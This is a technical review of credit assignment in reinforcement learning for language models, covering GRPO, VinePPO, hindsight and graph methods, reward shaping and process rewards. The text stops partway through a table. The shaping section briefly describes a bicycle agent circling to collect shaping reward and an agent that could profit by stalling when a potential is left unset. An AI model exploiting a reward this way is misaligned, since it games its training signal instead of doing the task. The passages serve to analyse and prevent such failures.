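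Calculating mutual information exactly is impractical for long texts, so the team estimates it from the training batch. For each piece of reasoning, they calculate how likely the model would have been to write it after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its problem, the prompt that produced it should give the highest likelihood. The *retrieval accuracy* is the share of cases in which it does. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignored the problem would score about 1.6%, the same as guessing. A second version of the measure compares the likelihood under the true prompt with the likelihood under a mixture of all the prompts.

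In the main experiments, the team trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B as an agent on tasks that included Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses slippery ice. Without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy remained high. The reasoning also became shorter in all eight settings where the team measured its length, the opposite of the trend in the hierarchical reasoning study.

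### Why low reward variance may cause collapse

The proposed explanation starts with prompts on which all attempts score about the same. GRPO assigns little or no credit on these prompts, but the training loss often includes other terms, such as a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model and an entropy bonus that encourages varied output. These terms change the model even when the reward provides no learning signal.

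Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal buckets by the variance of their rewards. The gradient from the reward was larger in each higher-variance bucket, while the gradient from the other terms was about the same in all six. They describe the reward gradient in the lowest bucket as nearly vanishing in the main text, but as substantial and almost useless in a figure caption. Either way, updates from these prompts contain little information about what worked. They argue that the KL and entropy terms then push all reasoning towards the same templates.

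Their remedy is to rank the prompts by reward variance and train on only the highest-ranked ones, keeping enough to account for a set share of the total variance, typically 90%. With PPO, the peak success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. With GRPO, it rose from 12.1% to 21.1% on Sokoban but fell from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake. In another test, the team divided the prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each. Success on Sokoban was 21.1% and 19.5% with the two higher-variance quarters, and 10.7% and 11.0% with the two lower ones.

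Filtering for prompts with highly varied rewards helps only if the variance reflects what the agent did. On FrozenLake, the advantage of filtering disappeared when 80% to 100% of the movement was random. The same problem applies to early plans, because later steps usually cause most of the variance in reward. Filtering therefore ensures that there is some credit to assign, but not that the opening plan receives the right share.

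Across training runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information was therefore the better guide to success, though only a moderate one. But when the team kept every prompt and used only its eight best and eight worst attempts, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

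Some good plans also suit almost every problem. A programming agent that always reproduces the bug first would write much the same opening for every bug report, which would lower its mutual information. Sokoban and several other tasks also give rewards along the way, so *RAGEN-2* is only partly a test of learning from a single final reward.

The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their findings do not contradict each other. But *RAGEN-2* shows that varied reasoning and rising semantic entropy are not enough to establish that a model is planning for the problem it was given.

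### Large gains from the final score

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of learning from outcome rewards. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose fivefold during training. DeepSeek chose not to use a process reward model, so nothing scored the reasoning itself (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, 2026). The model still began to check its own work and reflect on it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also wrote longer reasoning as it improved. Longer reasoning can include more planning, but it is weak evidence of better plans. In their work on Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues showed that dividing each answer's update by its length can itself make wrong answers longer.

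Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens behind a gain of this kind. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The original model wrote the answers, but at every position they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. Where these differed, they inserted the trained model's token.

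The two models' tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, but using the other model's tokens there raised the original model's accuracy to 18.4%, about 90% of the full gain. The answers also became nearly twice as long, because each replaced token affected everything the original model generated after it.

The researchers then tested how much of the gain came from the opening and how much from later choices:

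| What the original model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 10.0% |
| Only the opening word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |

A single opening word, "Alright", therefore produced 35% of the gain. It probably leads the model into a more deliberate style of reasoning that it had already learned, but it is not a plan for any particular problem. After training, the model used this opening so consistently that 16 answers to a problem contained only 3.2 different openings on average, down from 15.6.

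This fits the earlier calculations about noise, which imply that a general habit should be much easier to strengthen than a plan specific to one problem. General habits also make reasoning look more alike across problems, so mutual information can fall despite a real improvement.

Later choices added 5.2 percentage points, more than the opening did. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce this benefit, so the trained model had learned something about when and how to change course. The experiment does not show which of the later tokens belonged to plans. It also does not show how training assigned credit, since either accurate credit for those tokens or many noisy updates could have produced the same preferences.

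### New strategies or old ones?

If a model's plans improve, training may have built new strategies or made the model choose better among those it already had. Researchers usually investigate which happened using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This measures ordinary accuracy when k is 1 and indicates which problems the model can solve at all when k is in the hundreds.

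*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of training often improves pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k unchanged or lower. On this view, training mainly makes existing solutions more likely, and it can make others so rare that they no longer appear in the sample. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found signs of such a loss. Their trained model solved 61.4% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, while the original model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%.

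*Select and Improve* (2026) also provides evidence for selection. It trained models on controlled mixtures of two types of problem. After training, the models were almost perfectly accurate, and the share of answers that used forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it. The models had learned which reasoning pattern to use for which problem, so when one type dominated the mixture, the corresponding pattern became far more common. A count of planning phrases can rise in the same way if the training problems favour answers that use them.

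In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found evidence of new strategies in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for expanding and contracting strings of symbols. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for reducing a string to the right final symbol. They made the harder problems too long to solve within the 256-token limit using only the basic rules, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rules into one step.

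At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO training on easier levels, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first improved at the basic rules. Valid shortcuts began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and had overtaken basic steps by about 12,500. This resembles the two phases in the hierarchical reasoning study, but here the researchers could verify that the new steps were valid rather than rely on phrases.

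The study also explains how GRPO can select useful steps even though the reward doesn't identify which step caused a success. When rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO strengthens a feature if it appears in a larger share of successful attempts than of failed ones. Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in 50% of the successes and 75% of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its successful attempts, would train it to imitate the shortcut in both successes. In the experiments, models trained with rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stopped improving, and they used many more invalid shortcuts.

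These findings are compatible if training builds new strategies from steps that the model already sometimes takes. Suppose a solution needs five independent choices and the model makes each correctly 10% of the time. It will find the solution about once in 100,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 80%, the model will find the solution in about a third of attempts, which makes the strategy new in practice even though the model already took each step some of the time. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits in ways that the original model rarely managed in 1,024 attempts.

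Outcome rewards can therefore build new early plans from steps the model already tries, but only if some of its attempts succeed along the way.

### From better plans to accurate credit

After enough updates, a model can learn to prefer the better plan even if many of the individual updates favored the worse one. So even clear evidence that a model's plans improved would not show that each plan received the right credit.

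A plan can also become more common for reasons other than the credit it receives. The model may get better at carrying it out, which raises its success rate, or a change learned in other parts of the answer may affect planning through shared weights. Harmless habits can also become more common if they happen to accompany successful reasoning.

The text of a plan may not determine what the model does next. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding final answers does not ensure that the written reasoning contributes to them. Plans could therefore sound better as answers improve without causing the improvement.

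A direct test would stop training at several points, resample from just before a planning step, and compare the step's measured advantage with the credit it received. The method in *Thought Anchors* could be used to measure the advantage, but with 100 continuations that keep the step and 100 that resample it, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about seven percentage points. For a five-point advantage to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 1,600 continuations in total. At the average length of the attempts in that study, checking the credit for a single early sentence would require generating nearly seven million tokens.

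## Training experiments: better estimates from the same final reward

Some remedies still use only the final reward to judge each attempt, but try to estimate more precisely how much each step changed that reward. Measuring the effect of a single early sentence to within a few percentage points takes millions of tokens, and a training method has to assign credit to thousands of steps in every update using far fewer.

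### What a baseline can remove

Subtracting a baseline costs almost nothing, and it leaves the average update unchanged whatever its value. Summed over the possible options a, the baseline's share of the average push is:

b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because ∇log π(a) is ∇π(a) divided by π(a). The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. With two equally likely plans, the baseline pushes away from plan A by b/2 when the agent picks A and towards it by b/2 when the agent picks B, so the two pushes cancel on average. If b differed between the plans, they would not cancel, so a baseline must not depend on the step receiving credit.

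GRPO departs slightly from this rule because the group mean includes the rollout's own reward. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, averages only the other rollouts' rewards.

For the plans that succeed 55% and 50% of the time, the signal matches the noise after about 840 trajectories with no baseline and about 400 with a baseline of 0.525. No other fixed number does better here. Splitting the credit at the moment after the plan shows what noise remains:

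r − V(before) = [V(after) − V(before)] + [r − V(after)]

The first bracket is the plan's advantage, +0.025 or −0.025. The second comes from what happens afterwards and has a standard deviation of about 0.5. A baseline fixed before the agent chooses cannot reduce this variation. Removing it requires replacing the observed reward with an estimate of V(after), either from a critic or from sampling more endings.

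### Finishing a partial solution many times

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaced PPO's critic with sampling. A language model can resume from any point in its reasoning when given the text up to there. At each boundary between reasoning steps, VinePPO samples nine continuations and uses the share that reach the right answer as the estimated value of that point. It credits every token in a step with the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it. The model doesn't train on the continuations.

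The experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on school and competition mathematics. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger. All other settings were the same as PPO's, so the gain over PPO came from the value estimates.

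The team then checked those estimates for the larger model on competition problems. They treated the average of 256 continuations as the true value of each point and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average.

| Test | PPO's critic | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | rising to 65% during training | 70% to 90% throughout |
| Finding the best of five possible next steps | near chance for most of training | consistently high accuracy |
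| Error as the solution progresses | grows | shrinks |

PPO's critics had scored 0.7 to 0.9 on the usual measure of a critic's quality, the share of the variance in returns that it explains. These scores made the critics look well trained, but a critic could get them by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it could not tell good steps from bad ones within a problem.

The critic's error was smallest early in the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization. But even a critic with a small error can fail to give useful credit for planning. If plan A succeeds 55% of the time and plan B 50%, and the critic predicts 52.5% after either, both predictions count as correct, but the choice between the plans gets no credit.

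Estimates from sampled continuations are least accurate when the result is still uncertain, as it often is just after a plan. With nine continuations, the closest possible estimates to a true value of 0.5 are 4/9 and 5/9, both just outside the 0.05 margin. VinePPO's high accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from points where the result is nearly settled.

Branching also doesn't reduce the computation needed to gather evidence about an opening plan, unless the agent rarely tries that plan. Averaging the results of nine continuations from just after the plan cuts the variance of its estimated success rate to a ninth of what a single result would give. But each continuation is nearly as long as a complete attempt, and nine more complete attempts would reduce the noise in the average update about as much. Branching helps more with rare plans. If plan A appears in 1% of attempts, nine continuations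 from one of them provide nine more observations of plan A, while ordinary sampling would need about 900 attempts to provide as many.

### The dispute over value estimates

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic partly out of doubt that it could be accurate at every token when only the last one is rewarded. Measurements in *VinePPO* support that doubt for a carefully tuned PPO critic. The doubt may not apply to all critics, though, because VC-PPO, which trains the critic on actual results before the policy starts to change, scored higher than GRPO in its own paper's tests.

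Kazemnejad and colleagues draw a different lesson from the critic's failure. In most deep reinforcement learning, the policy starts out random, so they think it makes sense to use computing to gather more experience rather than to perfect each update. Because a language model is already capable when training begins, they argue that more of the computing should go into getting each update right. Whether they are right depends on what plain GRPO would have achieved with the same computing.

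### Counting the cost of every token

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study.

Their *Monte-Carlo reward* resembles VinePPO's credit. It cuts each answer at five fixed positions, samples up to four continuations from each cut, and adds the change in estimated value across each segment to GRPO's credit. With four continuations per cut, the continuations account for 91% of all generated tokens. Evenly spaced cuts would give almost the same figure, because a continuation would average half the answer's length and the 20 continuations would together be as long as ten complete answers. This ratio doesn't depend on length, so longer answers would not reduce the continuations' share of tokens.

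On the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates. But with the same 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the Monte-Carlo reward made 50. The Monte-Carlo reward then finished 14.3 points behind. A repeat with twelve new random seeds also varied the number of continuations:

| Continuations per cut | Gap to GRPO, equal tokens | Gap to GRPO, equal training time |
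|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

The gaps are smaller at equal training time because a computer can generate continuations in large batches, while most of GRPO's time goes to updates.

These comparisons stopped early, when the faster method had used up its tokens. In another study, with answers of up to 768 tokens, the team gave four variants as much training time as GRPO needed to use its full token budget. The reward with four continuations finished 3.3 points behind GRPO. A variant that also trained on the continuations finished 5.2 points behind because its updates took much longer. A VinePPO-style variant and the reward with one continuation each finished 1.1 points behind, although the gap for the one-continuation reward was not statistically significant.

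Singh and colleagues also tested a simple critic, a linear model that predicts success from the language model's internal activations. One version credited each segment with the change in the critic's prediction, and the other used the critic only for the baseline. At equal tokens, the first version scored 0.4 points below GRPO, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second scored 0.7 points above it. At equal training time, they scored 1.2 and 0.7 points below GRPO, respectively, because fitting the critic lengthened training by nearly a quarter.

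These results do not contradict the speed advantage over PPO that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured for *VinePPO*. They also used a different recipe, in which they cut solutions at reasoning steps, sampled nine continuations from each cut, and started with models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues describe their variants as adaptations and leave open whether faithful reproductions would do better.

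Their evidence is also narrow. All the training problems were mathematics problems with numeric answers, and responses were limited to 380 or 768 tokens. At the 380-token limit, 73% of the first samples were cut off before the end, so the models partly learned to finish in time. A task with hundreds of turns could have a few decisions that matter far more than any segment of a short answer, but sampling continuations for such a task would also require restoring its environment each time.

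### Choosing problems instead of steps

Singh and colleagues found that the low-compute critic was more useful for choosing training problems. It predicted the model's chance of success on 24 candidate problems, and the model trained on the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two others picked at random.

This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B for the same number of tokens, and by 1.0 and 0.5 points for the same training time. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates gave no such gain, so the benefit came from the choice of problems. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems.

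The selection was supposed to help by avoiding groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, since these produce no update. It did avoid such groups, but accuracy did not rise in the settings where it avoided the most. The selection helped when the candidate problems were on average too hard for the model, so that choosing problems with success rates near 50% meant choosing easier ones. This rule predicted the result in five of six further tests. It also fits the earlier derivations, in which low success rates weaken the credit for every step.

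Selection mainly made improvement come sooner. On Qwen3-0.6B, it led by 1.9 points at the end of the usual training budget, but after twice as much training the lead was only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Doubling GRPO's learning rate without selection produced the same gain on that model.

### Four ways to pick out turns in a long task

Several recent methods try to identify which turns in an agent's attempt mattered without using sampling to estimate the value of every turn. Three of the four methods below used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

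| Method | How it picks turns | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | The model rescores its actions after being shown the successful outcome | 8.3% of training time |
| GraphHCA | It merges identical situations across rollouts and compares their success rates | 0.062% of the time per iteration |
| PROVER | A judge proposes a segment, and new continuations test it | A judge model and extra rollouts |
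| Self-Credit | The agent cites earlier turns in its own summaries | No extra model calls for comparing cited turns |

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which applies the hindsight principle. The exact hindsight ratio divides an action's probability given success by its ordinary probability. HCAPO estimates only the probability given success, then divides it by the average of these estimates across all actions in the same trajectory.

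That substitution can give planning steps too little credit. Suppose a single token decides between plans A and B, and knowing that the attempt succeeded raises the probability of plan A from 0.5 to 0.6. The true ratio is 1.2. If the other actions in the trajectory are routine and average 0.9, HCAPO's ratio is about 0.67, so the plan gets less hindsight credit than a routine step that was almost certain anyway. The effect is weaker for longer actions because HCAPO averages over their tokens. HCAPO also removes negative hindsight credit from successful attempts, so the plan would lose a bonus but not be penalized.

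With a 7-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues report success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Agents on WebShop also needed fewer steps, about 5.8 instead of 7.8.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hindsight ratio can be computed without running the model a second time if the environment is deterministic and success depends only on the current situation. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is then the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. For plan A in the repair example, that is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, the same ratio as before. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio, so hindsight credit becomes the change in value on a logarithmic scale.

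To estimate the values, GraphHCA combines the eight attempts at a task into a graph with one node for each distinct situation. This can remove some of the noise from later steps. If an attempt under plan A and one under plan B reach the same situation, and only one of them then succeeds, that difference in luck affects both plans' estimates equally. If the attempts never meet again, each plan's estimate is the share of its own attempts that succeeded, and there may be just four of those. Written reasoning almost never repeats word for word, so the method suits environments with a limited number of situations.

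Two of the method's design choices affect early plans. It discounts success by 5% per step, so a plan that succeeds 60% of the time but takes ten steps longer ranks below one that succeeds 40% of the time. It also standardises the credit among all actions taken from the same situation. If attempts split evenly between two actions, the credits are +1 and −1 whether the estimated success rates are 55% and 50% or 100% and 10%. Small and possibly accidental differences therefore get the same weight as large ones.

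Zhu and colleagues report the largest gain over GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, where success rose from 71.1% to 95.7%. On WebShop, it rose from 64.1% to 81.3%.

PROVER, from Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, limits sampling to a single segment of a successful attempt. It works in three steps:

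1. A language model acting as a judge compares the successful attempt with failed ones and proposes a short run of turns that may explain the difference.
2. The system restores the environment just before and just after those turns, and the agent finishes the task several times from each point.
3. If the success rate is higher from the second point, the tokens in the segment receive extra credit in proportion to the difference.

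The judge decides only where to look, so a poor choice mostly wastes samples. But the third step discards negative estimates, which biases the credit upwards. For a segment with no effect in a task with a 50% success rate, four continuations from each point give a positive estimated difference about 36% of the time. If the discarded negatives count as zero, the segment is credited with an average improvement of about 14 percentage points.

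Averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, PROVER improved on GRPO by 9.91% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.12% with a 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%. PROVER also had a higher average than a version of GRPO that received the same number of extra rollouts. This is a fairer test than most, but it did not account for the computing used by the judge.

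*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the summaries that long-running agents write when their context fills up. The agent has to cite the earlier turns that contained important evidence, and training then looks for similar turns in the other attempts at the same question. A cited turn in a successful attempt gets extra credit unless a failed attempt also cites a similar turn. The extra credit is larger if at least two successful attempts cite similar turns. A turn cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones can get extra blame.

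The comparison guards against an agent that cites everything, because turns cited in both successes and failures lose their bonus. But two citations are little evidence. If exactly two attempts cite a useless turn and each has a 50% chance of success, there is a 25% chance that both succeed and the turn gets the largest bonus.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches. It beat the best competing training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

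### What a log of text can leave out

Only PROVER restores the environment and tries again, while the other three methods work from the original attempts. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell whether a step helped or hurt.

The proof uses a hidden state with two possible values, 0 and 1, each of which occurs half the time. The log doesn't record the state, and the text before the agent's choice is always the same. The agent takes action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, and it always succeeds. Nobody has seen what the other action would have done in either state, so the log fits two opposite possibilities:

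| | Action 0 in state 1 | Action 1 in state 0 | Average effect of action 1 over action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | would fail | would succeed | +0.5 |
| Possibility 2 | would succeed | would fail | −0.5 |

More logs of the same kind would not help distinguish the two possibilities, because both produce identical logs. Zhang also proves that comparing the two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, as long as both actions are possible in that state and the same policy and scoring are used after each.

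In a pure reasoning task, the text contains nearly the whole state, so this problem mostly disappears. Even there, Zhang warns that rereading the text does not exactly reproduce the model's earlier internal state. The remedy is to repeat supposedly identical branches and measure how much they differ. Agents have more hidden state, such as the contents of a database or the load on a server. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail, 19 proposed methods that explicitly dealt with limits on replaying a situation, and 10 dealt with information missing from the log.

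### Conflicting ways to reweight tokens

Other methods estimate no values at all and simply give some tokens more weight than others. Their rules disagree most about what to do when an attempt fails:

| Method | Tokens it singles out | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | those with little apparent effect on the answer | less credit | less blame |
| HICRA | planning phrases | more credit | less blame |
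| Self-Credit | turns the agent cites | more credit, unless failures cite them too | more blame, if only failures cite them |

An influential planning sentence in a failed attempt therefore keeps its full penalty under Li and colleagues' method, gets a smaller one than usual under HICRA, and may get a larger one under Self-Credit. Each rule is plausible, because an influential step is more likely than an irrelevant one to have caused the failure, but a later mistake may also have ruined a good plan. The weight reflects only how much the step might matter, so the method must still determine whether it helped.

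Giving a token the same extra weight after successes and failures doesn't make its credit more reliable, because the signal and the noise grow by the same factor. Giving extra weight only after successes can reinforce a turn that is associated with failure, and so can HICRA's softer penalty. Self-Credit's rule for turns cited in both successes and failures is meant to prevent this.

Most of these methods also leave the sign of the credit unchanged. Singh and colleagues say the same about HAPO and EAPO, two other methods that move credit between the tokens of an attempt. A method that keeps the sign can give the good plan less blame than the deletion in the repair attempt that failed because of a deleted file, but it can't give the plan the +0.1 it deserves. PROVER leaves failed attempts as they are, and HCAPO multiplies their reward of 0 by the hindsight ratio, so every turn in them still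 gets a hindsight value of 0. Among the four agent methods, only GraphHCA can give a good early turn positive credit in a failed attempt, because it values the turn by the results of all attempts that passed through the same situation.

### Higher scores and accurate credit

The results for agents suggest that better credit estimates may improve training, but higher benchmark scores are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Scores for the same baseline can differ by as much as the reported gains. On WebShop, with the same 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 66.1% in Tan and colleagues' comparison and 75.4% in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. The second score is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO score from an earlier paper and matched its settings.

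A more informative comparison changes only the credit rule. In one version of GraphHCA, Zhu and colleagues valued each situation by its best observed continuation instead of the average of all observed continuations. This is a poor estimate of value, because a single lucky success makes a bad situation look good. Success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, so the more accurate rule helped. But the cruder rule still scored 19 points above GRPO, so most of the improvement over GRPO did not require an accurate estimate of the chance of success. Both rules favour shorter routes to the goal, which may explain part of that improvement.

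Extra credit can also raise scores by making updates larger. Several of these methods add a term to GRPO's credit or multiply parts of it by more than 1, which can act like a higher learning rate. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a higher learning rate alone matched the gain from choosing problems.

Training can also reduce accuracy even when credit points in the right direction. Singh and colleagues took the part of the Monte-Carlo reward's update that GRPO could not have produced and compared it with a separate estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. When they gave the reward a high weight, the cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction) stayed at or above 0.969 throughout training, yet accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The model's output became much more random and moved far from the original model's, which they interpret as a sign of optimising the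 reward too hard.

Shuffling the credits among the steps of each attempt can separate accurate credit from these side effects, because it keeps the credits' sizes and total but removes any link to what each step did. Singh and colleagues used a shuffled reward to check their measure of direction, and the shuffled reward's similarity to the improving direction was about zero. Training a second agent on shuffled credits would extend the check to benchmark scores, because any gain that agent still showed could not have come from crediting the right steps.

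## Training experiments: shaping and process rewards

Training can also credit an early step by scoring unfinished work. A designer, a person or another model can score a good opening as soon as the agent writes it, before later steps add noise. But training may then strengthen whatever the scorer rates highly, whether or not it leads to success.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

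In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point (retold in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides). In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such bugs to a particular kind of added reward and described a kind that avoids them.

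Their method gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the situation is. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives what remains:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

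The policy does not affect the starting state, so if the potential is zero at the end of the task, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose the repair agent must write a test, find the fault and edit the code, in that order. Let γ be 1, and let the potentials before these steps be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, falling to 0 after the last step. The final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

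| Step | Potential before | Shaped reward (success) | Shaped reward (failure) | Sum from here on (success) | Sum from here on (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a test | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Find the fault | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Edit the code | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |

A success earns 0.8 in total and a failure −0.2, each 0.2 below its original reward. An agent that deletes its test and writes it again loses 0.3 and then regains it, so it gains nothing by repeating this.

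Setting the final potential to zero matters in practice because training systems cut off attempts that run too long. Suppose an attempt reaches the limit after the agent has found the fault, and the software leaves the last potential at 0.7. The agent then receives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 without repairing anything. After finding the fault, it would therefore do better to stall unless its chance of a successful edit was above 70%.

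Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states with its conditions. An added transition reward that preserves the best policies in every environment and for every original reward must have the potential form, apart from rescaling the reward or shifting it by a constant. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but they are not guaranteed to be.

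### Why the added reward cancels

The last two columns of the table show a limit on what shaping can do for early credit. From any step onward, the shaped rewards add up to the final reward minus the potential before that step, so writing the test gets 1 − 0.2 after a success and 0 − 0.2 after a failure. If a step's credit is the full return, shaping acts as a baseline, because the later additions cancel and leave only −Φ(current situation), which does not depend on the step the agent takes there.

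Schulman and colleagues derive this for any discount factor, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that with γ = 1 the average REINFORCE update is the same with and without shaping. A good potential can still reduce noise in the updates, as any good baseline can, but it adds no information about which plan is better. In GRPO, shaping has no effect if the shaping terms enter only through each rollout's total reward. Every rollout in a group starts from the same prompt, so shaping lowers each total by the same Φ(start), and subtracting the group mean removes this shift.

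Shaping does give credit earlier when training uses less than the full return. If a step is credited only with its own shaped reward, the agent gets +0.3 for writing the test, even if it later ruins the repair. Schulman and colleagues show that generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is an intermediate case. With the critic's estimate as the potential, summing the shaped rewards with a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ, gives exactly the GAE formula.

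Learners that update value estimates one step at a time also benefit from shaping, because without it the final reward takes many trajectories to reach the early estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that a learner with shaping behaves just like an unshaped learner whose value estimates started out equal to the potential, as long as both learn from the same experience and choose actions by the differences between their estimates. Klassen's slides note that the ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy, which the designer would need to know already.

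Bringing credit forward can favour the wrong plan if the potential is inaccurate. Suppose plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 40%, but the designer assigns a potential of 0.4 to the situation after plan A and 0.6 to the situation after plan B. Updates based on full returns still favour plan A on average, but updates based only on the immediate shaped reward always favour plan B. The shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a learner that looks only one step ahead will not find that policy.

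### Grading the steps

A *process reward model* is a network trained to score individual steps. Its scores rarely have the potential form, so using them as rewards usually gives up the guarantee. The case for using one starts with the many reasonable steps that an outcome reward punishes. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had another language model judge each step of a GRPO-trained model's answers to 500 competition problems, without telling it whether the final answer was right. In failed answers, 51.5% of the steps were correct, yet GRPO gave them all negative credit. In successful answers, 6.6% of the steps were wrong and got positive credit.

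These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because a correct step can still belong to a hopeless approach, and averaging over many rollouts removes much of the misplaced blame. A stronger argument for step scores is that they can provide a signal where the outcome reward has none. In one GRPO run that Yu and colleagues examined, all eight answers in the group had the same reward in 58.77% of training steps.

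*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions from the model. One scorer learned from these labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Another learned from final answers alone to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer.

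The team used a form of reinforcement learning called *expert iteration*, which samples many candidates, keeps the best and trains the model to imitate them. When they selected by final answer, they kept one solution to each problem that had the right answer. When they used the outcome-trained scorer, it chose the best of 96 complete solutions. With the step-trained scorer, each step was a separate episode. The scorer picked the best of 96 candidate steps and the model continued from there, so later results could not affect the credit for an earlier step.

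| Training after imitating written solutions | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, best of 96 | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
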